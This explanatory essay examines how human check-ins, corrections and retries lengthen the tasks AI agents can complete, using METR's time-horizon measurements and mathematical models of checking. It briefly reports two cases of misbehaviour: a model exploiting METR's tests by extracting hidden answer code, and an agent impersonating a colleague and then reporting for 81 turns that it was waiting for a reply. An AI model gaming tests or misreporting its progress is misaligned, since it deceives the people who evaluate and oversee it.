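# How human check-ins and corrections extend the length of tasks AI agents can finish

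## What an agent's task horizon measures, and why it leaves people out

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. For example, it might write some code, run it, read the error message, edit the code and run it again. Suppose a small firm asks an agent to move its billing records from an old database to a new one, a job that would take a skilled programmer two days. Left alone, the agent would probably fail. But a programmer at the firm checks in occasionally and corrects it three times. First, the agent has read European dates as American ones. Later, it is about to delete some customers as duplicates when they are different people with the same name. Finally, the finished version bills everyone with two accounts twice. After each correction the agent redoes the faulty part, and by evening the new database works.

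Researchers mostly test agents without human help. This isolates the agent's own ability, but it doesn't measure the pair's effective horizon, which is how long a task the agent and a person could finish together. The billing job came out well because four conditions held, any of which can fail: the programmer found the errors when checking, the errors could still be fixed, the agent had a fair chance of getting each part right on the second try, and the programmer spent far less than two days on it.

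### How METR measures a horizon

The usual measure of what an agent can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. A benchmark score of 60% means little to anyone who has not seen the questions, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead expresses a task's difficulty as its length, the time a skilled human would need to do it alone. The paper's 170 tasks came from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, thirtyfold if possible, by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

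To get the human times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks while being timed, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. On the two sets that contain the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR excludes the failures because, it says, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Where nobody produced a usable time, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite METR introduced in early 2026.

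Then comes the agent's turn at the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it makes six independent runs at each one, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it may generate, and a program scores the result. An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the fall, which one can write as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

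where *t* is the task length, *β* sets how steeply success drops, and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. That *h* is the 50% horizon. It is an unassisted horizon, since nobody helped. For any other success rate *p*, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the corresponding length as

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

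so that the 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4)^(1/*β*). In the 2025 data the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

These formulas give a rough estimate for the billing job. Suppose the agent is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model whose 50% horizon METR estimated at 320 minutes. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, *β* is about 0.86, and the curve gives it a 28% chance of completing a 16-hour task. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about an hour or less.

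The curve simplifies the data. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results with a more flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily harder outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply it by ten. For the same reason, a finding that human help multiplies a horizon by some factor means little without the starting length.

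### Neither running time nor permission to delegate

The hours in an agent's five-hour horizon measure how hard the task is, not how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and often write in one go what a programmer would work out by trial and error.

These hours also depend on who is timed. METR times professionals who start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelance contractor would. When Kwa and colleagues tried agents on a small set of fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code, and the agents' success rate fitted the contractors' times but not the maintainers'. So the two-day billing job might take whoever built the old database only a morning. That person is also the most likely to supervise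 the agent, which makes it harder to say how much labour the firm saved.

A firm also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. A 50% success rate is poor for most purposes, and the agent fails some tasks of about the horizon's length on every run. METR notes that some tasks, where reliability is critical and checking is difficult, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Nobody can yet measure a horizon at that level, because a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, almost none of them faulty. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

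*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on real office tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute that ran it. The six included the two that score highest on Epoch's general capability index, but none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Tests without a second person

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, so that people and agents can attempt them on equal terms without knowing the background. The suite therefore omits much of the context of a job, such as earlier conversations or long familiarity with a piece of code. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", including novelty, limited resources and surroundings that change while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, though over the years they improved at a similar pace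 on messier and less messy tasks. They struggled most where they got no feedback on whether they were on the right track, or where they had to look for information missing from the instructions.

Kwa and colleagues sorted samples of failed runs by cause. In 16 of 32 failures by OpenAI's o1, the agent had given up too early, and in 12 of 31 by a version of GPT-4, it had kept repeating an action that did not work. A colleague watching the run would probably have noticed either problem and could have helped, but the test did not include one. Both models are now long out of date.

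None of the tasks in the older suites involves an exchange of several messages with a human. METR says this makes it unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. An agent with that horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project "with the same level of feedback from a manager", or it might be able to do the project with no help at all. METR says neither reading is the right one, because the suite contains nothing that would distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless for a ten-minute task, which a person would do without consulting anyone. But most work that takes people months requires collaboration, so a horizon of that length compares an agent working alone with a person who worked with others.

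A long task in METR's sense resembles debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up and solve them in parallel. So a manager who cuts a project into independent pieces and hands them over one by one has given the agent short tasks, not lengthened its horizon. Check-ins lengthen the horizon only if they help with work whose parts depend on one another.

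### The estimates in late 2026

Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon at two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and at 110 minutes for o3, from early 2025. Horizons doubled about every seven months over that period. METR found that horizons on the larger task suite of early 2026 had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dated November 20, 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a week means 40 hours and the curve keeps its earlier slope, such a model would finish the two-day billing job alone about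 69% of the time and a two-week job about 36% of the time, so the jobs that need the programmer are now longer than before.

The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and they were already hard to measure with the early 2026 suite. Of its 228 tasks, 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Cotra (2026) reported that March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had passed nearly every task in the suite. By May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The new suite extends to longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

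In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary variation between people would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore much more reliable than the horizon for any one model, but a comparison between assisted and unassisted work depends on the horizon for one model.

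Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it exploiting the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such runs.

There is some work that a program cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, who judged none of the results useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it, but the suite has too few such tasks to support a trend. Faisal also reports a calculation by the investor and author Ramez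 Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. It put the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google DeepMind. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Company work differs from METR's tasks in several ways at once, so the ratio does not isolate a cause. But if agents are weakest at tasks where success is hard to verify, those are also the tasks that a person has to check.

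### How supervised work runs

The billing job began with a prompt in which the programmer described the two databases and what the new one had to do. The agent then worked until something stopped it. A turn is the agent's work from one human message to the next stop, and it may consist of one step or many.

A check-in is any point at which a person looks at the work, or answers a question about it, before the agent continues. The agent started two of them. It stopped to ask which currency some old invoices were in, and again to get approval for deleting the supposed duplicates, because the programmer had set it to ask before deleting anything. The programmer started the others by interrupting the agent when the dates looked wrong and by reviewing the finished version.

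Check-ins and interventions are easy to confuse. An intervention is human input during the task that changes what the agent does, by correcting it, redirecting it or giving it new information. The answer about the currency and the three corrections were all interventions. If the programmer had looked at the dates, found no problem and let the agent continue, that would have been only a check-in. Granting an approval is also only a check-in, because the agent does what it was about to do anyway.

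After the review, the agent with the billing records made a retry, which is a new attempt at all or part of a task after someone has noticed a failure. It knew which customers it had charged twice, and it kept everything that already worked. METR's six runs per task are not retries, because each starts from nothing and no one tells the agent what went wrong in the previous one.

METR explains that estimating how much an agent speeds up programmers from its task horizon would require knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand. That requires much more detailed data than test scores, such as code editor logs or screen recordings. The time people spend on these activities may not fall as horizons grow, because an agent that fails less often may make mistakes that take longer to fix.

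## What it means for a human-agent pair to have a longer horizon

The programmer and the agent finished a two-day job that the agent would probably have failed alone. One success does not establish a two-day horizon for the pair, just as one passed test does not establish a horizon for an agent. Measuring the pair's horizon would require having them attempt many jobs of different lengths and recording how much the person did on each. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues for tests like this, which treat the person as part of the system being tested and look for results that neither the person nor the AI could reach alone.

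### Success rate, rule and human time

A pair's effective horizon depends on three things: the success rate *p* that the work requires, the rule *r* for when the person steps in, and the human time *m* allowed per hour of task length. It is the longest task length at which the pair still reaches the required rate:

$$H(p, r, m) = \max\{t : S(t, r, m) \ge p\}$$

Here *S* is the pair's success rate on tasks of length *t*. If *m* is zero, *H* is the agent's unassisted horizon.

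The rule matters because the same ten minutes can help a lot or a little, depending on how the programmer uses them. If the programmer spends them on the billing records in the first hour, the misread dates are found before the agent has built anything on them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for a user, and each amounts to a rule. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for support. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent does the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is blocked or needs a sign-off. An observer can only watch the agent or shut it down, so the pair's horizon is the same as the agent's.

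Rules also differ in what the agent does while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who is shared by many tasks and available only some of the time. In the model, an agent with an open question continues any work that does not depend on the answer.

A comparison between a human-agent pair and a lone agent has to use the same agent in both cases. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, which is the software around the model that runs its tools, manages its memory and handles retries. If the pair has a better harness than the lone agent had, some of the gain comes from the harness rather than the person.

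A human-agent pair's horizon means little unless we also know how much time the human spent. If the agent fails at a two-day migration and the programmer does all of it by hand, the pair has still completed a two-day task. If the person takes over every task, the pair's horizon is just the person's own and would be the same without the agent.

Roboticists met this problem long ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined "robot attention demand" as the fraction of the task time that a user must spend on the robot:

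$$\text{RAD} = \frac{\text{IE}}{\text{IE} + \text{NT}}$$

IE is the time spent interacting with the robot, and NT is how long the user can then neglect it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. If one minute of instruction allows nine minutes of neglect, the demand is 0.1. The demand approaches 1 for a robot under full remote control. Such a robot may reach any place its driver can steer it to, but the driver does all the navigating.

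### A curve instead of a number

An informative report therefore plots the effective horizon against human minutes per hour of task length, with the success rate and rule held fixed. The curve starts at the agent's unassisted horizon. By 60 minutes per hour, a skilled person has enough time to do the task alone, so we learn little about the agent from results beyond that point. Suppose one pair reaches 16 hours with 5 human minutes per hour, and another reaches 20 hours with 40. The second pair has the longer horizon, but its person works for more than 13 hours on a 20-hour task, while the person in the first pair works for 80 minutes on a 16-hour task.

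EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. If half the tasks must succeed, the curve for this work probably starts at under three hours with zero minutes of human help. But the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models, so different kinds of work need different curves.

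Points further along the curve are harder to find. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. But one intervention may take ten seconds and another two hours, so counting them is not enough to place these tasks on the curve.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" that is close to the curve. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a required success rate, a standby user becomes more involved, first approving or rejecting its actions, then giving feedback, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The evaluation finds the least involvement the agent needs for a fixed set of tasks, whereas the curve shows the longest tasks it can finish with a given amount of involvement. But the evaluation measures involvement by the user's role rather than by time, and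 an approver who reads everything carefully may spend more time than a collaborator.

Minutes of human effort per hour is a sensible unit if that effort grows in proportion to the task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) assumes it does, and counts effort as the sum of specifying, verifying, correcting and decomposing the work. In this model, a better agent lowers the effort per decision, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is mostly an assumption. It could fail if one high-level instruction settles many later decisions, or if the agent learns during the task. A report should also give the total minutes, so that readers can distinguish a long briefing from steady supervision.

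### Running time, speed-up and permission

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, including that of agents working in parallel and agents making no progress.

A long run can be a sign of failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A quick check by a person might have ended this, which would have shortened the run but lengthened the pair's horizon.

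Productivity speed-up compares the human time spent with the human time saved. In *Leverage Laws*, Loosmore (2026) defines a task's leverage as the hours of human work the agent displaces, divided by the hours a person spends specifying the task, dealing with interruptions and reviewing the result. If the programmer spends 80 minutes on the billing job, which displaces 16 hours of human work, its leverage is 12. The pair would still finish the job if the programmer had to spend 16 hours on it, but the leverage would be 1.

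Even when interventions are brief, people may not feel they have saved time. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports a study of CowPilot, a web agent that lets its user step in. On standard tasks, people intervened for 23.9 seconds on average and the agent ran for 93.1 seconds. Participants gave a neutral rating when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent.

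Work that nobody would otherwise have done has no obvious speed-up. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI model of that name, includes a survey in which the people who built the model rated 151 of 455 completed AI-assisted tasks as infeasible for them without AI. These ratings are opinions, and it is hard to infer task length from them, because a task that one researcher can't do may take a specialist an afternoon.

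Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, because a developer can make even a very capable agent ask permission before every action. Many Atria Dawn researchers let their agents skip approvals, mainly so that long runs would not stall. Skipping approvals can change how often a person catches an error, but it does not make the agent any better at the work.

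### Which kinds of help extend the agent's reach

A person can contribute to a task in at least six ways.

| Contribution | Example from the billing job | Extends or replaces the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the task | Having the agent move customers first and invoices later | Extends, unless finding the division is most of the work |
| Supplying facts or access | Giving the agent the old database's password | Extends |
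| Settling what is wanted | Deciding whether to keep closed accounts | Extends |
| Catching an error | Noticing the misread dates | Extends, if the agent can then fix it |
| Ordering a retry | Sending back the version that bills people twice | Extends |
| Doing a step by hand | Writing the currency conversion | Replaces |

A person replaces part of the agent's work, rather than extending its horizon, when they do work that the task length already includes. A skilled human doing the migration alone would also have to get the password from somebody and ask about closed accounts, so supplying the password or the answer takes over none of the agent's work. But that human would have to write the currency conversion, so a programmer who writes it for the agent has done part of the task.

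Advice can come close to doing the agent's work for it. A programmer who says "The dates look wrong" leaves the agent to find the cause. With "Swap the first two fields on line 40", the programmer has already worked out the fix and the agent only has to apply it. The amount of time the human spends helps distinguish the two, since finding the line takes longer than noticing the problem, although an expert may do both in seconds.

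Most human help seems to extend what the agent can do rather than do the work for it. The Atria Dawn researchers recalled the most consequential difficulty in each of 588 tasks. Human intervention resolved 76.0% of these difficulties, and the agents recovered from 23.0% on their own. People added context or clarified requirements in 35.2% of cases, and diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%. They edited part of the work in 3.2% and took it over in 0.7%. These figures rely on a team's recollections about its own model, and "diagnosed the problem or changed the method" could include many cases in which a person told the agent exactly what to do.

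Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Code, its coding agent. Of 500,000 interruptions by users, 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 7% were to take the next step themselves. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were to get credentials or access. Claude sorted the interruptions and stops into these categories.

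### Hard cases

Suppose an agent solves 1,000 separate one-hour problems, and a person checks each answer and sends back the wrong ones. The pair has done 1,000 hours of work, but under METR's rule for independent problems, this still counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The checks raise the success rate on one-hour tasks. If the job required all 1,000 answers to be right, the pair would need a 99.93% success rate on each problem to have a 50% chance of success, assuming errors are independent. The pair could be this reliable on one-hour problems without ever finishing a two-hour problem.

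A vital hint at the start is harder to classify. Suppose the old database stores amounts in cents, and the agent will fail unless someone mentions it. Mentioning it takes ten seconds, or less than one second per hour of a 16-hour task. If the fact is part of the background, a fair test would include it in the task description for both the agent and the timed humans. Loosmore argues that every task requires a certain amount of information, which the person must convey during planning, interruptions or review. On this view, a person who leaves out the hint at the start must supply it later.

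But a hint can also be the main idea of the solution. If a skilled human would have needed six hours of a sixteen-hour task to discover that idea, the person who gives the hint has done six hours of the task, perhaps years ago on another project. The pair should then get credit only for the remaining ten hours.

A reviewer who rejects bad work without explaining why is still intervening, because the agent has to try again. This can extend the horizon when the agent's results vary between attempts. METR found that GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A silent reviewer who never erred could therefore raise success to about two-thirds of these tasks, but no more, however many times the agent tried. An automatic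 test that returned only "pass" or "fail" would work as well and take no human time.

People may also change their goals partway through a task, as when the firm decides halfway through the migration that it wants all bills in euros. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) presents a benchmark for such interruptions on the web, where the agent's earlier actions may already have changed something outside the agent. For the effective horizon, success should mean meeting the final goal, and the task length should be the time a skilled human would need to meet that goal from the beginning. If the task length also included work discarded after a change of goal, a firm could lengthen its pair's horizon by changing its instructions more often. The new instruction also shouldn't be counted as correcting a mistake, since the agent was doing what the firm had asked.

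The last case is a person who finishes the final 5% of a task by hand. On a 16-hour task, that is 48 minutes, or three minutes per hour, which looks like very little human time. An automatic scorer would have failed the agent's unfinished version, so those 48 minutes turn a failure into a success. Yet the last 5% may be the one part the agent could never do, such as reconciling the new accounts with the bank's. The pair did complete a 16-hour task, and its curve should include it, but the report should list the 48 minutes as work by hand because they are no evidence that check-ins help the agent get further.

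### The argument in four premises

An agent working alone fails a long task if it makes a fatal error and doesn't correct it. Check-ins give a person the chance to correct such errors along the way, so the agent doesn't need to get through the whole task unaided. The claim that this extends the horizon depends on four premises, all of which held for the billing job.

1. Detection: a check-in reveals the error while there is still time to act. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and the agents acted on it in only 7. So there is often something for a person to find. Finding it is another matter: Claude judged that human review would have reached the fault in just 31 of the 95 runs.

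2. Repair: the person or the agent can undo the damage. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and the agent would have repeated it. Some damage also lies outside the agent. Resetting the agent that called itself Alex Turner would not have restored the name on its account.

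3. A fair chance on retry: once it has the correction, the agent can get the faulty part right. On the Atria Dawn project, 354 outputs needed substantial revision, and the AI made the revisions after human feedback in 75.4% of these cases. That is encouraging, but it shows who did the revising, not how many attempts each revision took.

4. Modest human cost: the person spends far less time than the task would take a skilled human alone. That time includes checks that find nothing wrong. Interruptions have further costs, and *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with incomplete instructions, lists the strain of switching attention, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust when it asks too much. If this premise fails, the pair may still finish the longer task, but only because the person has put in the hours.

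## How checking and retrying change the odds

A simple mathematical model shows how check-ins could turn an agent that nearly always fails a long task into part of a pair that often finishes it. The model begins with the agent alone. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of task length, however far it has already got. In other words, its hazard rate is constant. Its chance of completing a task of length *T* is then

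$$S(T) = 2^{-T/h} = e^{-LT}, \qquad L = \frac{\ln 2}{h}$$

where *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *L* is the hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so *h* is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success: an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Suppose the firm gives its 16-hour billing job to an agent with a two-hour horizon, a little shorter than GPT-5's. The job is eight half-lives long, so the agent has a 1 in 256 chance (0.4%) of finishing it alone.

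Ord found that the constant-hazard curve fits METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It puts the 80% horizon at just under a third of the 50% horizon, whereas METR measured about a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. The two curves differ much more on tasks far beyond the horizon. For the billing job, the logistic curve with a slope of 0.86 gives the lone agent a 14% chance of success, while the constant-hazard curve gives 0.4%. In a February 2026 update, Ord accepted a newer analysis by Gus Hamilton, which suggests that hazard rates fall as a task goes on. The constant-hazard model therefore probably understates what an agent can do alone on a long task and overstates how much a person adds, but it is the easiest model for seeing why checks help.

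### Splitting a task is not enough

Suppose the programmer cuts the billing job into eight two-hour pieces. The agent has a 50% chance at each piece, so its chance of getting all eight right is 0.5 to the eighth power, or 0.4% again. Any other division gives the same result, because the chances for the pieces always multiply to the chance for the whole. Dividing a task helps only if it makes the pieces easier or lets somebody check the work partway through.

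The gain comes from noticing that a piece has failed and redoing only that piece. Suppose the programmer checks the work after every two-hour piece, catches every error, and sends faulty pieces back. The pair then always finishes. Each piece takes two attempts on average, so the eight-piece job takes an average of 16 attempts, or 32 hours' worth of work for a 16-hour job. The number of attempts usually falls between 12 and 20.

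This result depends on the programmer checking along the way. If a reviewer checked only the finished job, even without ever missing an error, one mistake in the last hour would send the agent back to the beginning. Getting a correct version would then take 256 complete attempts on average, or 4,096 hours' worth of work.

The pair's chance of finishing the job also depends on how many attempts the firm allows on each piece before giving up. It is 10% with two attempts, 34% with three, and 78% with five.

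These figures depend on three strong assumptions. Going back to the last accepted piece must undo all the damage. A new attempt must have the same chance of success as the first, which is false if the agent keeps making the same mistake. The check must also catch every error, which is the easiest assumption to relax.

### Checks that miss errors

Let *p* now stand for the chance that the agent gets a piece right, and let *m* be the miss rate, the share of faulty pieces that the check wrongly accepts. Take 100 attempts at two-hour pieces and a miss rate of 10%. The agent gets 50 of them right, and the programmer accepts those. Of the 50 faulty ones, the programmer accepts five. So 50 of the 55 accepted pieces are sound, or 91%. In general,

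$$\Pr(\text{sound} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)m}$$

The billing job needs eight sound pieces in a row, which has a 0.91 to the eighth power, or 47%, chance of happening. The pair no longer always succeeds, but it succeeds far more often than the agent alone, which has a 0.4% chance.

For pieces of length *t*, the longest task that the pair completes half the time is

$$H = \frac{t \ln 2}{\ln\left(1 + m\,(2^{t/h} - 1)\right)}$$

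This is the effective horizon at a 50% success rate. With *h* at two hours, the formula gives these horizons, in hours:

| Miss rate | Check every 4 hours | Check every 2 hours | Check every hour | Ceiling (*h*/*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 20% | 5.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 10% | 10.6 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 20 |
| 5% | 19.8 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 40 |
| 1% | 93.8 | 139 | 168 | 200 |

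More frequent checks lengthen the horizon, but only up to the limit shown in the last column. When the pieces are very short, nearly all of them are sound, and the agent makes fatal errors at its usual rate *L*. The programmer misses a share *m* of those errors, so the agent and programmer together have a hazard rate of *mL* and a horizon of *h*/*m*. A programmer who misses one error in ten can extend a two-hour horizon to at most 20 hours, even by checking every minute.

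Infrequent checks fall short of the ceiling because long pieces usually fail. At four hours per piece, the agent produces three faulty attempts for every correct one, and each faulty attempt gives the programmer another chance to miss an error.

The share of errors the person misses therefore limits the length of task the pair can finish, and checking more often only brings them closer to that limit. A person who checks every four hours and misses 5% of errors extends the length to 19.8 hours, while one who checks every hour and misses 10% extends it to 17.1 hours. The miss rate is also fixed in the table, but a person who has to check every few minutes may start to skim, and then checking more often would lower the limit.

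A 50% success rate is too low for most firms, and higher rates require much better checks. If the programmer checks every two hours and misses 10% of the faulty pieces, the pair reaches 90% reliability only on tasks of up to 2.2 hours. To have a 90% chance of a correct billing system, the programmer could miss at most about 1.3% of the faulty pieces.

### False alarms and second reviewers

A reviewer can also reject work that was right. Let *f* be the share of sound pieces that the check wrongly rejects. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, by Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), works out the general case, in which an agent retries each step until an imperfect check accepts it. For one check per piece, the chance that an accepted piece is sound becomes

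$$\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)m}$$

and the average number of attempts per piece is one divided by the denominator.

Suppose the programmer misses 10% of faulty pieces and also rejects 20% of sound ones. The billing job then takes about 18 attempts, up from 14.5 without false alarms. The pair's 50% horizon also falls, from 14.5 hours to 11.8, because each unnecessary retry gives the agent another chance to make an error that the programmer misses. This lowers the horizon as much as raising the miss rate from *m* to *m*/(1 − *f*), here from 10% to 12.5%.

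If two reviewers, each with the programmer's error rates, read every piece and the firm accepts only what both approve, the 50% horizon rises from 11.8 hours to about 89 hours. The number of attempts rises only to about 25, although each attempt now needs two readings. Zhao and colleagues show that repeating a check improves the accepted work whenever the check is more likely to accept a sound piece than a faulty one.

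But the calculation assumes that the two people's mistakes are independent. If the agent has written something wrong that looks right to any programmer, both people will probably accept it, and the second reading adds little.

### How often to check

Frequent checks use up human time, and infrequent ones waste the agent's work. To find the best balance, go back to checks that catch everything and raise no false alarms. Let *c* be the cost of one check and *w* the cost of agent work per hour of task length. The job has *T*/*t* pieces, each piece takes e^(*Lt*) attempts on average, and each attempt costs *c* + *wt*. The total is

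$$C(t) = \frac{T}{t}\, e^{Lt}\,(c + wt)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives *Lwt*² + *Lct* = *c*, and the positive solution is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\left(\frac{c}{w}\right)^2 + \frac{4c}{wL}} - \frac{c}{w}\right)$$

The length of the whole job drops out, so a two-week project needs checks at the same intervals as a two-day one.

If a check costs $15 of the programmer's time and the agent costs $5 per hour of task length, the best interval between checks is about 1.8 hours. The interval doesn't need to be exact, since checking every two hours brings the expected cost of the billing job to $400, within a few dollars of the minimum. The expected cost is $666 with checks every half hour, $560 with checks every four hours, and $1,760 with checks every eight hours.

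If the agent's work costs so little that only the checks matter, the formula reduces to *t* = 1/*L*, or 1.44*h*. For the two-hour agent, the interval is 2.9 hours, and 63% of attempts fail. This failure rate is acceptable because a failed attempt wastes only the time the programmer spends rejecting it. The 16-hour job then takes about 15 checks. If each lasts ten minutes, the programmer spends two and a half hours checking, or about nine minutes per hour of task length. That ratio stays the same for longer tasks, as Liang assumed, and halves if the agent's horizon doubles.

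At the other extreme, checks are cheap compared with the agent's work, and the best interval is roughly

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{c}{wL}}$$

For an automatic test that costs $1 to run, this approximation gives a best interval of 46 minutes, and the exact formula gives 40 minutes. In this case, doubling the agent's horizon lengthens the best interval by only about 41%.

Zhao and colleagues derived the same formula for the best interval between checks and tested it on GPT-6 Astra, which got about 5% of steps wrong in chains of 16 arithmetic steps with very large numbers. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work and used earlier runs to predict which of several intervals would take the least work overall. They predicted intervals of 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, and all three predictions were right.

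This confirms the arithmetic under favourable conditions. The checking program had the correct answer and never made a mistake. Even in this uniform task, the error rate varied sharply between points in a chain, whereas the formula assumes a constant rate.

#### When longer pieces take longer to check

The formula also uses the same cost for every check, although an eight-hour piece takes longer to read than a one-hour piece. A check probably has a fixed cost, such as for remembering where the project stood, and a reading cost that grows with the length of the piece. Only the fixed cost is a reason to wait, because checking more often doesn't add to the total reading. Without a fixed cost, the best policy would be to check every step. Suppose the $15 for checking a two-hour piece consists of $5 to get back into the project and $5 to read each hour of work. The best interval then falls from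 1.8 hours to about one.

Some evidence suggests that checks get shorter when they are more frequent. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person checked some tasks only at the end and others also at intermediate points chosen by a formula. With the extra checks, each check took 38% less time because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

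Zhou and colleagues used a more realistic formula than the one above. In theirs, when something is wrong, the person goes through the steps in order, finds the first bad one, and has the agent start again from there. This keeps the sound work before the error. If the programmer could do this with the billing records, checking every two hours, the job would take about 12 attempts instead of 16, but the search would take extra time.

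The extra checks cut the time to complete a task by 13.5% on average. They saved about 29% when the error came early but only about 2% when it came in the middle, and they made tasks with late errors 4.5% slower. A late error leaves little work to redo, so the earlier checks take more time than they save. The tasks had only 8 to 16 steps and the researchers planted the errors, so the experiment is a better test of when to check than of how well people spot an agent's real mistakes.

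### The same rule on supercomputers

Operators of large computers have faced a similar problem since at least the 1970s. A scientific simulation may run for days on a machine with so many parts that one of them fails every few hours. The program therefore saves its state regularly, and after a crash it resumes from the last save. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses work. J. W. Young published a rule for the best interval in 1974, and J. T. Daly later refined it:

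$$t \approx \sqrt{2\mu C}$$

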